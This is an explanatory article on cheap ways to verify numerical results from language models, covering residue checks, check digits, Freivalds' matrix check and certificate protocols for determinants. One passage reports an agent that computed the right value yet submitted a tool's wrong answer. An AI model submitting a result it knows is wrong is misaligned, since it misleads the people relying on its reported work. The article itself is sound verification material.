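# Cheap independent checks for numerical and computational outputs of language models

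## What counts as a cheap independent check

A cheap independent check is a procedure that tests a result with far less work than it took to produce, and without trusting the person or program that produced it. For example, a solution to an equation can be checked by substituting it back in. Such checks are useful with language models because a model can return a wrong number that has the right form and roughly the right size.

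Suppose a user asks a model for the internal rate of return on an investment that costs 1,000 dollars today and pays back 400 dollars at the end of each of the next three years. This is the yearly interest rate at which the three payments together are worth exactly 1,000 dollars today. The correct answer is 9.70%, but the model answers 9.07%, which doesn't look odd. Software usually finds the rate by trying values and closing in on the right one. A reader could repeat that search, but it is quicker to discount each payment at the claimed rate and add the results. The sum 400/1.0907 + 400/1.0907² + 400/1.0907³ is 1,011.26 instead of 1,000, so the reader can tell that the model's answer is wrong without finding the correct rate.

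### Terms

A *checker* takes an input and a claimed result and accepts or rejects the result without relying on whatever produced it. The alternative is *recomputation*, doing the whole calculation again. A check counts as cheap only if it takes less computation than that.

A checker has *completeness* if it accepts every correct result that is properly presented, and *soundness* if it rejects every wrong one. Many checkers draw random numbers and so have a small, stated probability of accepting a wrong result, called the *soundness error*. This probability comes from the checker's own random draws, not from an estimate of how often the producer makes mistakes, so it holds even if the producer is trying to pass off a wrong answer. The textbook chapter *Interactive proofs* initially requires only that a true claim pass with probability at least 2/3 and a false one with probability at most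 1/3. Repeating the procedure and taking the majority verdict then reduces both error probabilities exponentially. If correct results always pass, a single failure is enough to reject, so a soundness error of 1/4 per run falls below one in a million after ten independent runs.

The interest-rate check needs no random numbers. The total present value of the payments falls as the rate rises, so exactly one rate makes it 1,000. But 9.70% is rounded, and discounting at that rate gives 1,000.02. A checker that required exactly 1,000 would reject the right answer, which is a *false alarm*. The checker therefore needs a *tolerance*, the largest discrepancy it accepts as rounding. A tolerance of ten cents works here because 9.69% and 9.71% give totals that are off by about 20 and 16 cents.

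*Coverage* is the share of possible errors that a check would catch. It is a weaker property than soundness, but it is the only one available for many practical checks. For example, a rule that rejects any rate above 100% catches a misplaced decimal point that turns the answer into 970%, but misses an error that turns it into 9.07%. Any coverage figure also depends on which errors the evaluator counts as possible.

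### Blum and Kannan's program checkers

The standard theory comes from Blum and Kannan's *Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (1995). According to *Interactive proofs*, they started from the fact that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program performs its task on every input. The usual substitutes are testing, which may not give much confidence, and formal verification, which may not be feasible on real programs (course notes, *Lecture 10*). Blum and Kannan settled for a smaller guarantee that covers one input at a time.

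Let T be a task, P a program that supposedly performs it, and C a checker. C may run P on other inputs of its own choosing, and it must finish in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. For every input x, C has to satisfy two conditions:

- If P is correct on every input, C accepts P(x) with probability at least 2/3.
- If P(x) differs from T(x), C accepts P(x) with probability below 1/3.

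Acceptance applies only to P(x), and P may still be wrong on any number of other inputs. Neither condition covers the case where P is right on x but wrong on some other input. C may then accept or reject, because its extra runs of P can land on the faulty inputs. The definition therefore allows false alarms, but only for programs that do have a fault.

*A Self-Tester for Linear Functions over the Integers* (2014) gives a small numerical example. A program P multiplies by a fixed number b, and the checker must decide whether its answer for one number a is right. The checker first runs a test that rejects P with probability at least 3/4 if P is wrong on more than 1/8 of its inputs. It then picks a random number x and compares P(a) with P(x) + P(a − x). The two agree if P is correct, since bx + b(a − x) = ba. If P is wrong on at most 1/8 of its inputs, each of the two random inputs hits a fault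 with probability at most 1/8, so a wrong P(a) goes undetected with probability at most 1/4. In this second step the checker uses P's own answers and only adds and compares, so it never has to multiply.

Those extra runs take time. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) notes that a checker of this kind may take longer than the original computation, and gives Blum and Kannan's own check of matrix rank as an example. The paper therefore sets a stricter requirement for certificates, which are extra output that lets a checker confirm a result with little work. The verifier must do less total work than any known algorithm that starts from the input alone. Anyone who pays for each call to a model has reason to prefer this requirement.

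### Why checking can cost less than computing

Factoring a number can take far more work than checking the factors. Finding the prime factors of 8,633 by trial division means dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on up to 89, the 24th prime, which leaves 97. Checking that 8,633 = 89 × 97 takes one multiplication. The gap widens quickly with size. For the product of two 20-digit primes, trial division can need more than 10¹⁷ divisions, while schoolbook multiplication of the factors needs 400 single-digit products. Better factoring methods exist, but *Interactive proofs* counts factoring among the most famous problems whose solutions are quick to verify but for which nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm.

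Checking takes less work than searching because a search has to rule out candidates, while a check only examines the one on offer. Multiplying 89 by 97 confirms that they give the right product, but it doesn't show that either number is prime, and multiplication can't confirm a claim that some number has no factors. A producer can make a result easy or hard to check by the form in which it states the result.

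How many problems are easier to check than to solve is still partly a matter of belief. The chapter says that for many problems checking "seems" easier. Some evidence comes from the problems that are, in a technical sense, the hardest a computer can solve in polynomial time. All of them have checkers that run extremely fast on parallel machines, and theorists believe, but have not proved, that no parallel machine can solve the problems themselves that fast.

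### When recomputation is the better choice

Many numbers in a model's answer are not worth checking this way. Current models can run code while answering, and a spreadsheet calculates the interest rate above instantly. For a calculation that short, recomputing takes about as much work as checking, and it gives the correct figure as well as showing whether the model's was right. A check is worthwhile when the computation is long or expensive, or when the user cannot repeat it because it ran on someone else's machines or used data and software the user lacks.

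Let R be the compute needed to recompute a result, c the compute needed to check it, and q the share of results that the check rejects. Checking every result and recomputing only the rejected ones takes c + qR per result on average, so checking saves compute when c < (1 − q)R. If a check takes one hundredth of the compute of recomputation and rejects one result in ten, the total is 11% of what recomputing everything would take. False alarms count towards q, so a check that produces many of them saves little. The formula leaves out wrong results that the check accepts, so it overstates the value of a check with poor coverage.

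Writing the checker also takes some one-off effort, and the checker can have bugs of its own. *Communication Efficient Checking of Big Data Operations* (2017) notes that earlier work on checkable algorithms stressed keeping the checker simple. A checker as complicated as the program it checks is likely to be about as hard to get right.

### Computation errors and specification errors

The answer of 9.07% is a *computation error*, a wrong result from the right inputs and formula. A *specification error* is a correct calculation that uses the wrong inputs or formula, or answers the wrong question.

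Suppose the contract pays the 400 dollars at the start of each year. The first payment arrives immediately, so the investor puts in only 600 and the correct rate is 21.5%. A model that places the payments at the end of each year and calculates correctly will answer 9.70%. The discounting check, run on the same year-end payments, will accept that answer however tight the tolerance. This error is also far larger than the digit slip that the check easily caught. *Communication Efficient Checking of Big Data Operations* likewise notes that a checker can never detect memory errors that entered the input data before the algorithm started, so error-correcting memory remains advisable even for computations that have a checker.

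Whether a checker should catch the timing mistake depends on how the task is defined. The mistake falls outside the task "find the rate for these three dated payments". But if the task is "find the rate for this contract", reading the contract is part of it, so a checker for the whole task has to start from the contract. A soundness guarantee covers only the stated task and input, so it doesn't protect a user who wanted a different task done.

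### What makes a check independent

A check can differ from the original work in its method, data or author, and it can easily differ in only one of these.

Discounting the payments is a different method from searching for the rate. A check that finishes faster than any known way of computing the result gives some assurance of independence, because it cannot simply be repeating the computation. Running the same program again is much weaker evidence, because it may expose a temporary hardware fault but will repeat any error caused by the program itself.

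Changing the method did not catch the misdated payments, because the search and the check both used the same table. Catching that error requires different data, such as the dates in the contract or the bank statement that shows when the money arrived. Gathering such data can take more work than the arithmetic, so a check that easily catches computation errors may require a fair amount of effort once it also has to cover the inputs.

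When a model writes both the solution and the code that checks it, one misunderstanding of the task can end up in both. Using a second model only partly solves this, because two models can make the same mistake. But Blum and Kannan's checkers show that a check can make heavy use of the program it is testing and still be sound. To be sound, the check must never take the program's answers on trust.

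### Proofs that a provider ran the stated model

Some checks test whether a provider ran a model as specified, which is not evidence that the model's answers are correct. Users of a hosted model cannot normally see whether the provider has substituted a cheaper model or cut the numerical precision. Faults also occur, and Anthropic disclosed a bug that for weeks had kept its service from choosing the most likely tokens, the word fragments that models produce. In TOPLOC, the provider records the largest values in the network's final hidden layer, and a verifier who holds the same model recomputes and compares them. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, compare the output instead. The verifier runs the model with the same random seed, and over 98% of the tokens match exactly when the provider has followed the specification. Three hundred tokens are enough to detect a model with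 weights cut to 4 bits almost without error. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, replaces the statistical comparison with a cryptographic proof that a published integer version of a model produced the given tokens, bit for bit. For a 32-billion-parameter model and 4,096 tokens, the proof took 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, and making such proofs takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens. Checking the proof takes 19 seconds on one processor core and does not require the weights. These methods are checkers in the sense above, but the task they check is "run this model on this prompt", so a faithful run that ends in the wrong answer of 9.07% passes all of them. Bad data from outside the model can pass as well. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), which describes a proof system for commercial model services, lists the truth of external tool outputs among the things the system does not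 protect.

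## A long multiplication checked by remainders

A long multiplication can be checked with less work than it takes to do. The checker divides both factors and the answer by the same small number, the *modulus*, and keeps only the remainders, or *residues*. The product of the factors' residues, divided by the modulus, should leave the same remainder as the answer. If it doesn't, the answer is wrong. With 9 as the modulus, this is called casting out nines. The earliest surviving description of it as a check on arithmetic is by the Indian mathematician Aryabhata II, from around 950.

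### Why residues carry through a calculation

Write the two numbers as a = 9q + r and b = 9s + t, where r and t are their residues. Then:

- a + b = 9(q + s) + (r + t)
- a − b = 9(q − s) + (r − t)
- ab = 9(9qs + qt + rs) + rt

The first term on each right-hand side is a multiple of 9, so only the second affects the residue. The residue of a product is therefore the residue of rt, and sums and differences work the same way. The argument holds for any other modulus. The steps can be chained, so the rule covers any calculation built from additions, subtractions and multiplications.

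Residues are easy to find for some moduli, such as 9 and 11. Every power of ten leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 9, so a number has the same residue modulo 9 as the sum of its digits. Modulo 11, ten is equivalent to −1, so the powers of ten alternate between 1 and −1. Alternately adding and subtracting the digits, starting by adding the rightmost, therefore gives a number with the same residue modulo 11.

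The product 4,827 × 6,593 = 31,824,411 can be checked using remainders modulo 9 and 11. The digits of the factors add up to 21 and 23, which leave remainders of 3 and 5 modulo 9. Since 3 × 5 = 15 leaves 6, the answer should also leave 6, and it does, because its digits add up to 24. For modulo 11, the digits are alternately added and subtracted, starting from the right. The first factor gives 7 − 2 + 8 − 4 = 9, and the second gives 3 − 9 + 5 − 6 = −7, which is equivalent to 4. Since 9 × 4 = 36 leaves 3, the answer should also leave 3, and 1 − 1 + 4 − 4 + 2 − 8 + 1 − 3 = −8 is equivalent to 3.

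Schoolbook multiplication needs 16 single-digit products here, while each check needs one small product and a pass over 16 digits. The gap grows with the length of the factors. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers takes 400 single-digit products, but checking the result still takes only one small product and a pass over about 80 digits.

### Three wrong answers

| Claimed product | Error | Modulo 9 | Modulo 11 | Modulo 101 |
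|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31,824,411 (correct) | 0 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| 31,842,411 | 18,000 | 6 | 7 | 40 |
| 318,244,110 | 286,419,699 | 6 | 8 | 79 |
| 31,834,311 | 9,900 | 6 | 3 | 20 |

The first wrong answer has two neighbouring digits swapped. Swapping neighbours a and b changes a number by 9 × |a − b| times a power of ten, so casting out nines cannot detect it. Bookkeepers use this in reverse and look for swapped digits when two totals that should agree differ by a multiple of 9. A check modulo 11 catches every such swap, because 11 is prime and does not divide 9, the difference between two unequal digits, or a power of ten.

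The second answer has an extra zero at the end, which makes it ten times the correct product. The error is therefore nine times the correct product, so the answer again passes the check modulo 9. The check modulo 11 catches the error unless the correct product is a multiple of 11. A rough estimate, 5,000 × 7,000 = 35 million, would also catch it.

In the third answer, the ten-thousands digit is one too high and the hundreds digit is one too low. The error is 10,000 − 100 = 9,900 = 9 × 11 × 100, so the answer passes both checks. A check modulo 101 alternately adds and subtracts pairs of digits, starting from the right, because 100 is equivalent to −1. The factors leave remainders of 80 and 28, whose product leaves 18, but the claimed answer leaves 11 − 43 + 83 − 31 = 20, so it fails this check.

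### What a modulus misses

Two numbers leave the same remainder modulo m exactly when m divides their difference, so a wrong answer passes the check exactly when its error is a multiple of m. If errors are spread evenly, the check misses about 1 in m of them. Using 9 alone misses 1 in 9, using 9 and 11 together misses 1 in 99, and adding 101 reduces this to 1 in 9,999. The moduli can be multiplied this way only if no two of them share a factor greater than 1. For example, agreement modulo 6 and modulo 9 shows only that the error is a multiple of 18, not of 54.

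Real errors are rarely spread evenly, and for some kinds we can work out exactly which ones the checks catch. A single wrong digit changes the number by 1 to 9 times a power of ten. The modulo 11 check always catches this error, and the modulo 9 check misses it only when a 0 has become a 9 or the reverse. If two neighbouring digits are wrong, the answer passes both checks only when 00 has become 99 or the reverse.

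### A prime drawn at random

A check with a fixed modulus misses every error that is a multiple of that modulus. Choosing the modulus at random after the model has answered removes the need to assume anything about how errors arise.

There are 135 primes between 1,000 and 2,000. An error below 100 million is divisible by at most two of them, because the product of any three exceeds a billion. If the prime is drawn at random from the 135, the check therefore fails to detect a given wrong answer with probability at most 2/135, or about 1.5%. This bound on the soundness error holds only if the producer can't predict the prime, since anyone who knew it could add a multiple of it to the correct answer and still pass the check. The random tests of matrix products rely on the same secrecy.

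The bound is often pessimistic. The errors 18,000 and 9,900 have no prime factor above 11, so a check with any of the 135 primes catches them. The extra-zero error is between 100 million and a billion, so at most two of the primes can divide it too. It equals 9 × 4,827 × 6,593, and 4,827 is 3 × 1,609, so 1,609 is the only prime in the range that would miss it.

A second independent draw lowers the bound to about 1 in 4,600. Longer numbers require larger primes. The product of two 50-digit numbers has at most 100 digits, so an error in it can have at most 16 prime factors above a million. There are 70,435 primes between one and two million, so the chance that a single random draw from them misses an error is at most about 1 in 4,400. A number's remainder modulo such a prime is a short *fingerprint* of the number.

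### When agreement is a proof

Checking enough remainders can prove the answer correct. If the claimed answer agrees with the product of the factors modulo 999, 1,000 and 1,001, any error must be a multiple of 999,999,000, the product of the three moduli, because no two of them share a prime factor. The true product of two four-digit numbers and any eight-digit answer are both below 100 million, so they differ by less than 100 million, and the only multiple that small is zero. The answer 31,824,411 passes all three tests, with remainders 267, 411 and 619, and is therefore correct.

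This proof takes three products of three-digit numbers, or 27 single-digit products, while redoing the multiplication takes only 16. The moduli together need about as many digits as the largest possible error, so the method offers little gain for a single multiplication. It is more useful when the intermediate numbers are much larger than the result. If an expression has terms hundreds of digits long but its value is known to lie between zero and a million, moduli with a product above a million are enough to prove a claimed value in that range.

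### Which digits models get wrong

Current models usually use a calculator or a short program for long multiplication, but most studies of their errors test them without these tools. Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, tested models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and the Qwen family. They measured difficulty as the total number of digits in the two factors times the number of non-zero digits, which gives 64 for 4,827 × 6,593 and 100 for two five-digit numbers without zeros. Accuracy fell sharply as this figure rose and was often near zero above 100.

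The resulting errors are far from evenly spread. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, asked models for products with no working shown. GPT-5.2 got every product right with factors up to 126, then gave 127 × 82 as 10,314 instead of 10,414. Sato also ran Qwen2.5-72B on every pair of factors up to 99. It made 141 errors, 127 of which were off by a multiple of 10, up to 100. A last-digit check, which is a check modulo 10, should miss one error in ten if errors are evenly spread, but here it misses at least nine in ten. A check modulo 11 catches all 127 of those errors, and a check modulo 9 misses only those of exactly 90.

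*Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) analyses 16,991 multiplications by small models. Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong 3,542 times, and in 92.7% of these cases the wrong digit had the same parity as the right one, compared with 44.4% expected by chance. If the units digit is correct, such an error is a multiple of 20, so checks modulo 4, 5, 10 and 20 all miss it. Checks modulo 9 and 11 both catch it when no other digit is wrong. In the two highest columns, 64% and 85% of the wrong digits were off by one. The answers were wrong by only 1.1% on average, so a rough estimate of size would have passed many of them. The parity pattern was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent from the Llama and Gemma models, so it can't be assumed to hold for models in general.

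A trained model can also fail to learn a particular stretch of digits. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on products of two four-digit numbers. It learned the first digit and the last three, but never the four in between, such as the 1824 in 31,824,411. Its errors were therefore mostly multiples of 1,000, so any check on the final digits would miss them.

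Every long multiplication includes addition, and checks by 9 and 11 perform very differently on some addition errors. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of 2025 to add numbers of up to 100 digits. Two kinds of mistake explained 87.9% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of those by GPT-5 and 92.4% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. One is a slipped carry, which on its own changes the sum by a power of ten, so both checks catch it. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) models such slips as a noisy estimate of the carry crossing a whole number, but Bolton and colleagues could not extend this account to multiplication. The other mistake is a shifted number. For example, shifting 555,555 one place left before adding 123,456 gives 5,679,006 instead of 679,011. The difference is 9 × 555,555. Any clean shift changes the sum by a multiple of 9, so casting out nines misses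 it. A check modulo 11 catches shifts by one or three places, the most common distances for most of the models, unless the shifted number is a multiple of 11. But Bie and colleagues required only the first six digits to match a shifted sum, and models often made further mistakes after those digits, so casting out nines would still catch some of these answers.

These are mostly counts of wrong digits, not of residues modulo 9 or 11, so they don't give the exact share of errors that either check would catch. They suggest that 11 is a better modulus than 9, and that 10 is a poor one.

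The residue check should also run as ordinary code, outside the model. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) gave models wrong answers to arithmetic problems. Llama-3.1-8B accepted answers that were 10 too high in 63% of trials and answers that were 11 too high in 36%, so it was most easily misled by the errors that a last-digit check also misses. A model may also submit a wrong answer after calculating the right one. In *When Tools Lie* (2026), an agent had to find 84 × 86 + 16 modulo 19, and its tool wrongly returned 0. The agent correctly wrote that the expression equals 7,240, which leaves a remainder of 1, but still submitted 0. It corrected the answer only in a version of the test that forced it to review its work.

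### Where residues fail

The rule fails for division because, as Kawada and Kellis point out, 12/6 = 2 and 42/6 = 7 have inputs with the same last digits but answers with different ones. The checker can instead test the multiplication that undoes the division. If a program discards the remainder, the checker needs it back to test dividend = divisor × quotient + remainder. The medieval mathematician al-Baghdadi treated square roots this way, according to *Extraction de la racine carree d'un entier naturel chez al-Baghdadi* (2019). He gave the root of 249 as 15 with remainder 24, and checked 249 = 15² + 24 modulo 9, where both sides leave 6. The size of the remainder needs a separate test, since 249 = 14² + 53 is also true.

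That separate test is a comparison, and residues don't show which of two numbers is larger. The numbers 5 and 14 have the same residue modulo 9, although only one of them is below 10. Residues can't be used to check rounding for the same reason, since rounding depends on the size of the part dropped. For example, 14 and 23 both have residue 5 modulo 9, but to the nearest ten they round to 10 and 20, which have residues 1 and 2.

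A residue check would produce constant false alarms on floating-point numbers, the usual computer format for decimals, because their results are rounded. The common 64-bit version keeps about 16 significant digits and rounds after almost every operation. Allowing a tolerance doesn't help, because residues don't show how close two numbers are. An answer that is off by one in its last digit fails just as an answer off by a million does.

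Storing money in whole cents avoids part of this problem. Three items at 19.99 dollars cost exactly 3 × 1,999 = 5,997 cents, and residues can check any total built from such products and sums. Taxes and interest still need rounding. A 7% tax on 1,999 cents is 139.93 cents, which rounds to 140. If the program also records the rounding error, here 7 hundredths of a cent, the checker can use residues to test 100 × 140 = 7 × 1,999 + 7 and separately confirm that the error is no more than 50 hundredths, or half a cent.

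### Check digits for copied identifiers

Models can also miscopy numbers, even when a program has done the arithmetic. Bie and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution sometimes failed to reproduce the sum its own program had calculated. A copied account number has no calculation to check, but many identifiers include extra digits that help detect copying errors.

Payment card numbers use the Luhn formula, which Luhn described in 1960. Starting from the right, the checker doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits, which must total a multiple of 10. For the digits 4827 6593 followed by a check digit, the sum before the check digit is 4 + 7 + 2 + 5 + 6 + 1 + 9 + 6 = 40, so the check digit is 0. The formula catches any single wrong digit and any swap of neighbouring digits except between 09 and 90. *Doubling modulo odd integers,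 generalizations, and unexpected occurrences* (2025) describes the doubling as modulo 9. This matches the standard rule for every digit except 9, which the standard rule leaves as 9 and doubling modulo 9 turns into 0. A checker written that way would miss a 9 replaced by a 0, or the reverse, in the doubled positions.

The international bank account number, or IBAN, has a stronger check. The checker moves the first four characters to the end, replaces each letter with a number from 10 for A to 35 for Z, and divides the resulting number by 97. The remainder must be 1. The specimen GB82 WEST 1234 5698 7654 32 becomes 3214282912345698765432161182, which leaves a remainder of 1. Because 97 is a prime that divides no power of ten, the check catches any single wrong digit and any swap of two different digits, however far apart they are. About one in 97 random corruptions goes undetected, compared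 with one in ten for Luhn.

Neither formula uses a secret, so a model that invents an account number can give it valid check digits. The supplier's old IBAN, or one copied from the next line of the invoice, will also pass. Catching that specification error requires a record of which account belongs to the supplier.

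## A matrix product and a determinant checked with random numbers

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. To multiply two square matrices A and B, one multiplies the entries of each row of A by the matching entries of each column of B and adds the results. The schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications for matrices with n rows, or a billion for n = 1,000. In the late 1970s Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check a product that takes about three million multiplications for matrices of that size. Kaltofen (2024), in *Encounters in Symbolic Computation*, describes it as possibly the first randomized algorithm in linear algebra.

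### Freivalds' check

The checker has A, B and a claimed product C, and proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a random list of n numbers, the vector t.
2. Multiply B by t, and then multiply A by the result, which gives A(Bt).
3. Multiply C by t.
4. Accept C if A(Bt) and Ct agree in every entry, and reject it otherwise.

Since A(Bt) = (AB)t, a correct product always passes. The check takes less work than recomputing AB because it only multiplies a matrix by a vector three times, to get Bt, A(Bt) and Ct, and each takes n² multiplications.

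Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but suppose a model returns a matrix C with 51 in place of 50. The checker compares A(Bt) with Ct for a random vector t. If t = (1, 1), then Bt = (11, 15) and A(Bt) = (41, 93), but Ct = (41, 94), so the checker rejects C. If t = (1, 0), both results are (19, 43), and the checker accepts the wrong answer. For any t, the two results differ only in the second entry, by t₂, so the check catches the error unless t₂ = 0. It therefore catches the error half the time if the entries of t are drawn uniformly from 0 and 1, and 99 times in 100 if they are drawn uniformly from the integers 0 to 99.

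The mismatch is in the second entry, which means the second row of C is wrong. Recomputing one row takes n² multiplications, so repairing a single bad row also needs little compute.

The miss rate is at most one half for any wrong product. Let D = C − AB. If C is wrong, D has a non-zero entry d in some row i and column j. Entry i of Dt is then d × tⱼ + s, where s depends only on the other entries of t. For any fixed choice of those other entries, this is s when tⱼ = 0 and s + d when tⱼ = 1. These values differ by d, so they can't both be zero. So in every pair of 0/1 vectors that differ only in position j, at least one exposes the error. With m possible values for each entry, at most one value of tⱼ makes d × tⱼ + s zero, so the miss rate is at most 1/m.

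Repeating the check multiplies the miss rates, but a wider range of entries has the same effect for less work. For n = 1,000:

| Entries of t | Checks | Multiplications | Share of schoolbook product | Miss rate at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1 | 3 million | 0.3% | 1 in 2 |
| 0 or 1 | 20 | 60 million | 6% | 1 in 1,048,576 |
| 0 to 99 | 3 | 9 million | 0.9% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0 to 999,999 | 1 | 3 million | 0.3% | 1 in 1,000,000 |

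The wider range makes the numbers longer, so each multiplication takes slightly more work. All of this assumes exact arithmetic. If the matrix software rounds its results, the comparison needs a tolerance.

### The Schwartz–Zippel lemma

Kaltofen also describes Kimbrel and Sinha's 1993 version of the check, which draws only one random integer x, between 0 and 2n − 3, and uses its powers 1, x, x², … as the vector t. For n = 1,000 this takes 11 random bits instead of 1,000. A wrong row of C produces a non-zero polynomial in x of degree at most n − 1, which has at most n − 1 roots. Since x has 2n − 2 possible values, the check again misses an error at most half the time.

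The Schwartz–Zippel lemma extends this argument to polynomials in several variables. If a non-zero polynomial has total degree d and each variable is drawn independently from a set of m numbers, the polynomial equals zero with probability at most d/m. Freivalds' check is the case d = 1, because each entry of Dt is a sum of multiples of the tⱼ. Schwartz and Zippel both presented their results at a conference in Marseille in June 1979, and DeMillo and Lipton had published a similar bound the year before.

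The lemma makes it easy to test algebra. Suppose a model expands (x + 2y)(3x − y) as 3x² + 6xy − 2y², where the middle term should be 5xy. The two expressions differ by xy. If x and y are random integers from 0 to 99, they agree only when x or y is 0, which has a probability of 1.99%, just under the lemma's bound of 2%. Random testing saves much more work when a formula is long in expanded form. The Vandermonde determinant for ten variables expands into 3,628,800 terms, but a well-known formula gives it as a product of 45 differences. Checking that formula at one random point takes a few hundred multiplications. If the values come from a range of a million, a wrong formula of the same degree passes with a probability of at most 45 in a million.

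The lemma fails for some kinds of computer arithmetic. Many programs store whole numbers in 64 bits and drop whatever doesn't fit, so they calculate modulo 2⁶⁴. In that arithmetic, 2⁶³ × x(x + 1) is a non-zero polynomial that equals zero for every x, because x(x + 1) is always even. Kaltofen shows that Freivalds' bound of one half still holds for 0/1 vectors, but a wider range may not improve on it. If an entry is off by 2⁶³, the check misses the error whenever tⱼ is even, so the range from 0 to 99 also misses it half the time. When the claimed results are whole numbers with nothing dropped, the checker can avoid the problem by calculating modulo a large prime.

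### Programs that test and correct themselves

Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld used random inputs to get correct answers from a program that is sometimes wrong. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) summarises their method. A self-tester first establishes that the program is right on most inputs, and a self-corrector then uses the program to find the right answer for any given input. The user can make each one's probability of failure as small as desired.

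If a program P should multiply by 7 modulo some fixed number, a tester can draw random x and y and check that P(x + y) = P(x) + P(y), which takes only additions. A program that multiplies by 6 would always pass this test, so the tester also checks that P(x + 1) = P(x) + 7 for random x.

The checker for linear functions described earlier compared P(a) with P(x) + P(a − x). The corrector instead computes only the sum, for several random x, and returns the majority answer. If P is wrong on 1% of inputs, each sum is wrong with probability at most 2%, and a majority of five sums is wrong less than once in 12,000 times. This works even if P(a) is always wrong.

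Products can be split in the same way. To correct a program's answer for a matrix product AB modulo a prime, the corrector draws random matrices R and S and adds up the program's answers for four products: RS, R(B − S), (A − R)S and (A − R)(B − S). The sum is AB if all four answers are right. Each pair of factors is uniformly random, so a program that fails on 1% of random pairs gives the right total at least 96% of the time. The corrector can then check the total with Freivalds' method and draw new R and S if the total fails.

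Self-correction is poorly suited to a language model that does arithmetic without tools. The corrector replaces the user's inputs with random numbers, most of which have full length and few zeros. Balter and colleagues found that accuracy in long multiplication falls as the number of non-zero digits rises. Self-correction would therefore turn an easy product such as 4,000 × 7,000 into four much harder ones.

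### A determinant with a proof attached

The determinant of a square matrix is a number made from sums and products of its entries. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) it is ad − bc, so the matrix A above has determinant −2. The determinant of a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with single-digit entries can have more than 2,400 digits. *On the Complexity of Computing Determinants* (Kaltofen and Villard, 2004) gives methods that take about n^3.2 bit operations for an n × n matrix, or n^2.7 with fast matrix multiplication, ignoring smaller factors.

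A checker has no simple equation to substitute a determinant into, so the solver has to supply more than the number. In a short 2026 paper, *Proof-of-work protocols for AI-generated solutions in mathematics*, Kaltofen proposes a protocol for AI solvers that may get some steps wrong. It adapts a protocol from *Linear Time Interactive Certificates for the Minimal Polynomial and the Determinant* (Dumas, Kaltofen and colleagues, 2016). The solver and the checker, which this literature calls the prover and the verifier, exchange several messages.

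The protocol uses *characteristic polynomials*. The characteristic polynomial of an n × n matrix B is the determinant of λI − B, where λ is a variable and I is the matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its constant term is the determinant of B, with the sign reversed if n is odd.

1. The solver sends its claimed determinant Δ.
2. The checker draws a random prime p, and both sides work modulo p from here on.
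3. The solver sends two numbers u and s for which uⁿ + s is not zero. They define a matrix Γ with u along the diagonal, −1 just above it and s in the bottom left corner. Its determinant is uⁿ + s. Let B = AΓ.
4. The solver sends f, the characteristic polynomial of B, and h, the characteristic polynomial of B without its last row and column. The checker confirms that f and h have no common factor.
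5. The checker draws a random number r for which f(r) is not zero.
6. The solver sends a vector w for which (rI − B)w = (0, …, 0, 1). The checker confirms this equation by multiplying it out. It also confirms that the last entry of w is h(r)/f(r), and that f(0)/(uⁿ + s), with the sign reversed if n is odd, equals Δ.

For the matrix A above, let p = 101, u = 1 and s = 0. Then B has the rows (1, 1) and (3, 1), f is λ² − 2λ − 2 and h is λ − 1. If the checker draws r = 5, then f(5) = 13 and h(5) = 4, and the solver sends w = (70, 78). The last entry of w is right because 13 × 78 = 1,014, which leaves a remainder of 4, equal to h(5), when divided by 101. The constant term of f is −2, which matches Δ.

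### What each test rules out

Because the prime is random, a wrong Δ is unlikely to pass, as with a wrong product in a long multiplication. The final comparison checks Δ against the polynomial f, using the fact that the determinant of AΓ is the product of the determinants of A and Γ. The polynomial f itself still has to be checked.

Cramer's rule, a formula for solving linear equations with determinants, gives the last entry of the correct w as h(r)/f(r), where h and f are the true polynomials. The checker confirms w by multiplication, so it gets the true ratio without calculating a determinant. A solver that sent false polynomials would pass only if they gave the same ratio at r, which it couldn't predict.

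Suppose the solver claims a determinant of −3 and sends the matching polynomial f = λ² − 2λ − 3. At r = 5, f equals 12, and 12 × 78 = 936 leaves a remainder of 27 instead of 4, so the checker rejects the claim. The checker would accept this claim at only one of the 99 values of r it may draw, r = 1. Dumas and colleagues prove that a false polynomial passes with probability at most (3n − 2)/(p − n) when r is drawn from all the numbers modulo p. This bound is 4 in 99 here, and about 3 in a billion for n = 1,000 and a prime near 10¹².

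Without the common-factor test, a solver could in some cases be certain of passing off a false determinant. If the true polynomials were (λ − 1)(λ − 2) and λ − 1, the false pair (λ − 5)(λ − 2) and λ − 5 would give the same ratio at every r where both ratios are defined. But the constant term of the first polynomial, which is used to find the determinant, would be 10 instead of 2. The test rejects the false pair because its polynomials share the factor λ − 5. It would also reject the true pair, which is why the protocol includes Γ. When the determinant is not zero and p is large enough, a random choice of u and s almost always gives true polynomials without a common factor.

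If the determinant of A is zero, the solver can instead send a non-zero vector v with Av = 0. If A has rows (1, 2) and (2, 4), the vector (2, −1) is enough.

### What the determinant protocol costs

The proof has three long parts of about n numbers each. Again leaving out smaller factors, the check takes about n² bit operations, which is close to the work of reading the matrix. For n = 1,000 and single-digit entries, the solver sends about 3,000 numbers. The checker needs about a million multiplications to test w and another million for the common-factor test.

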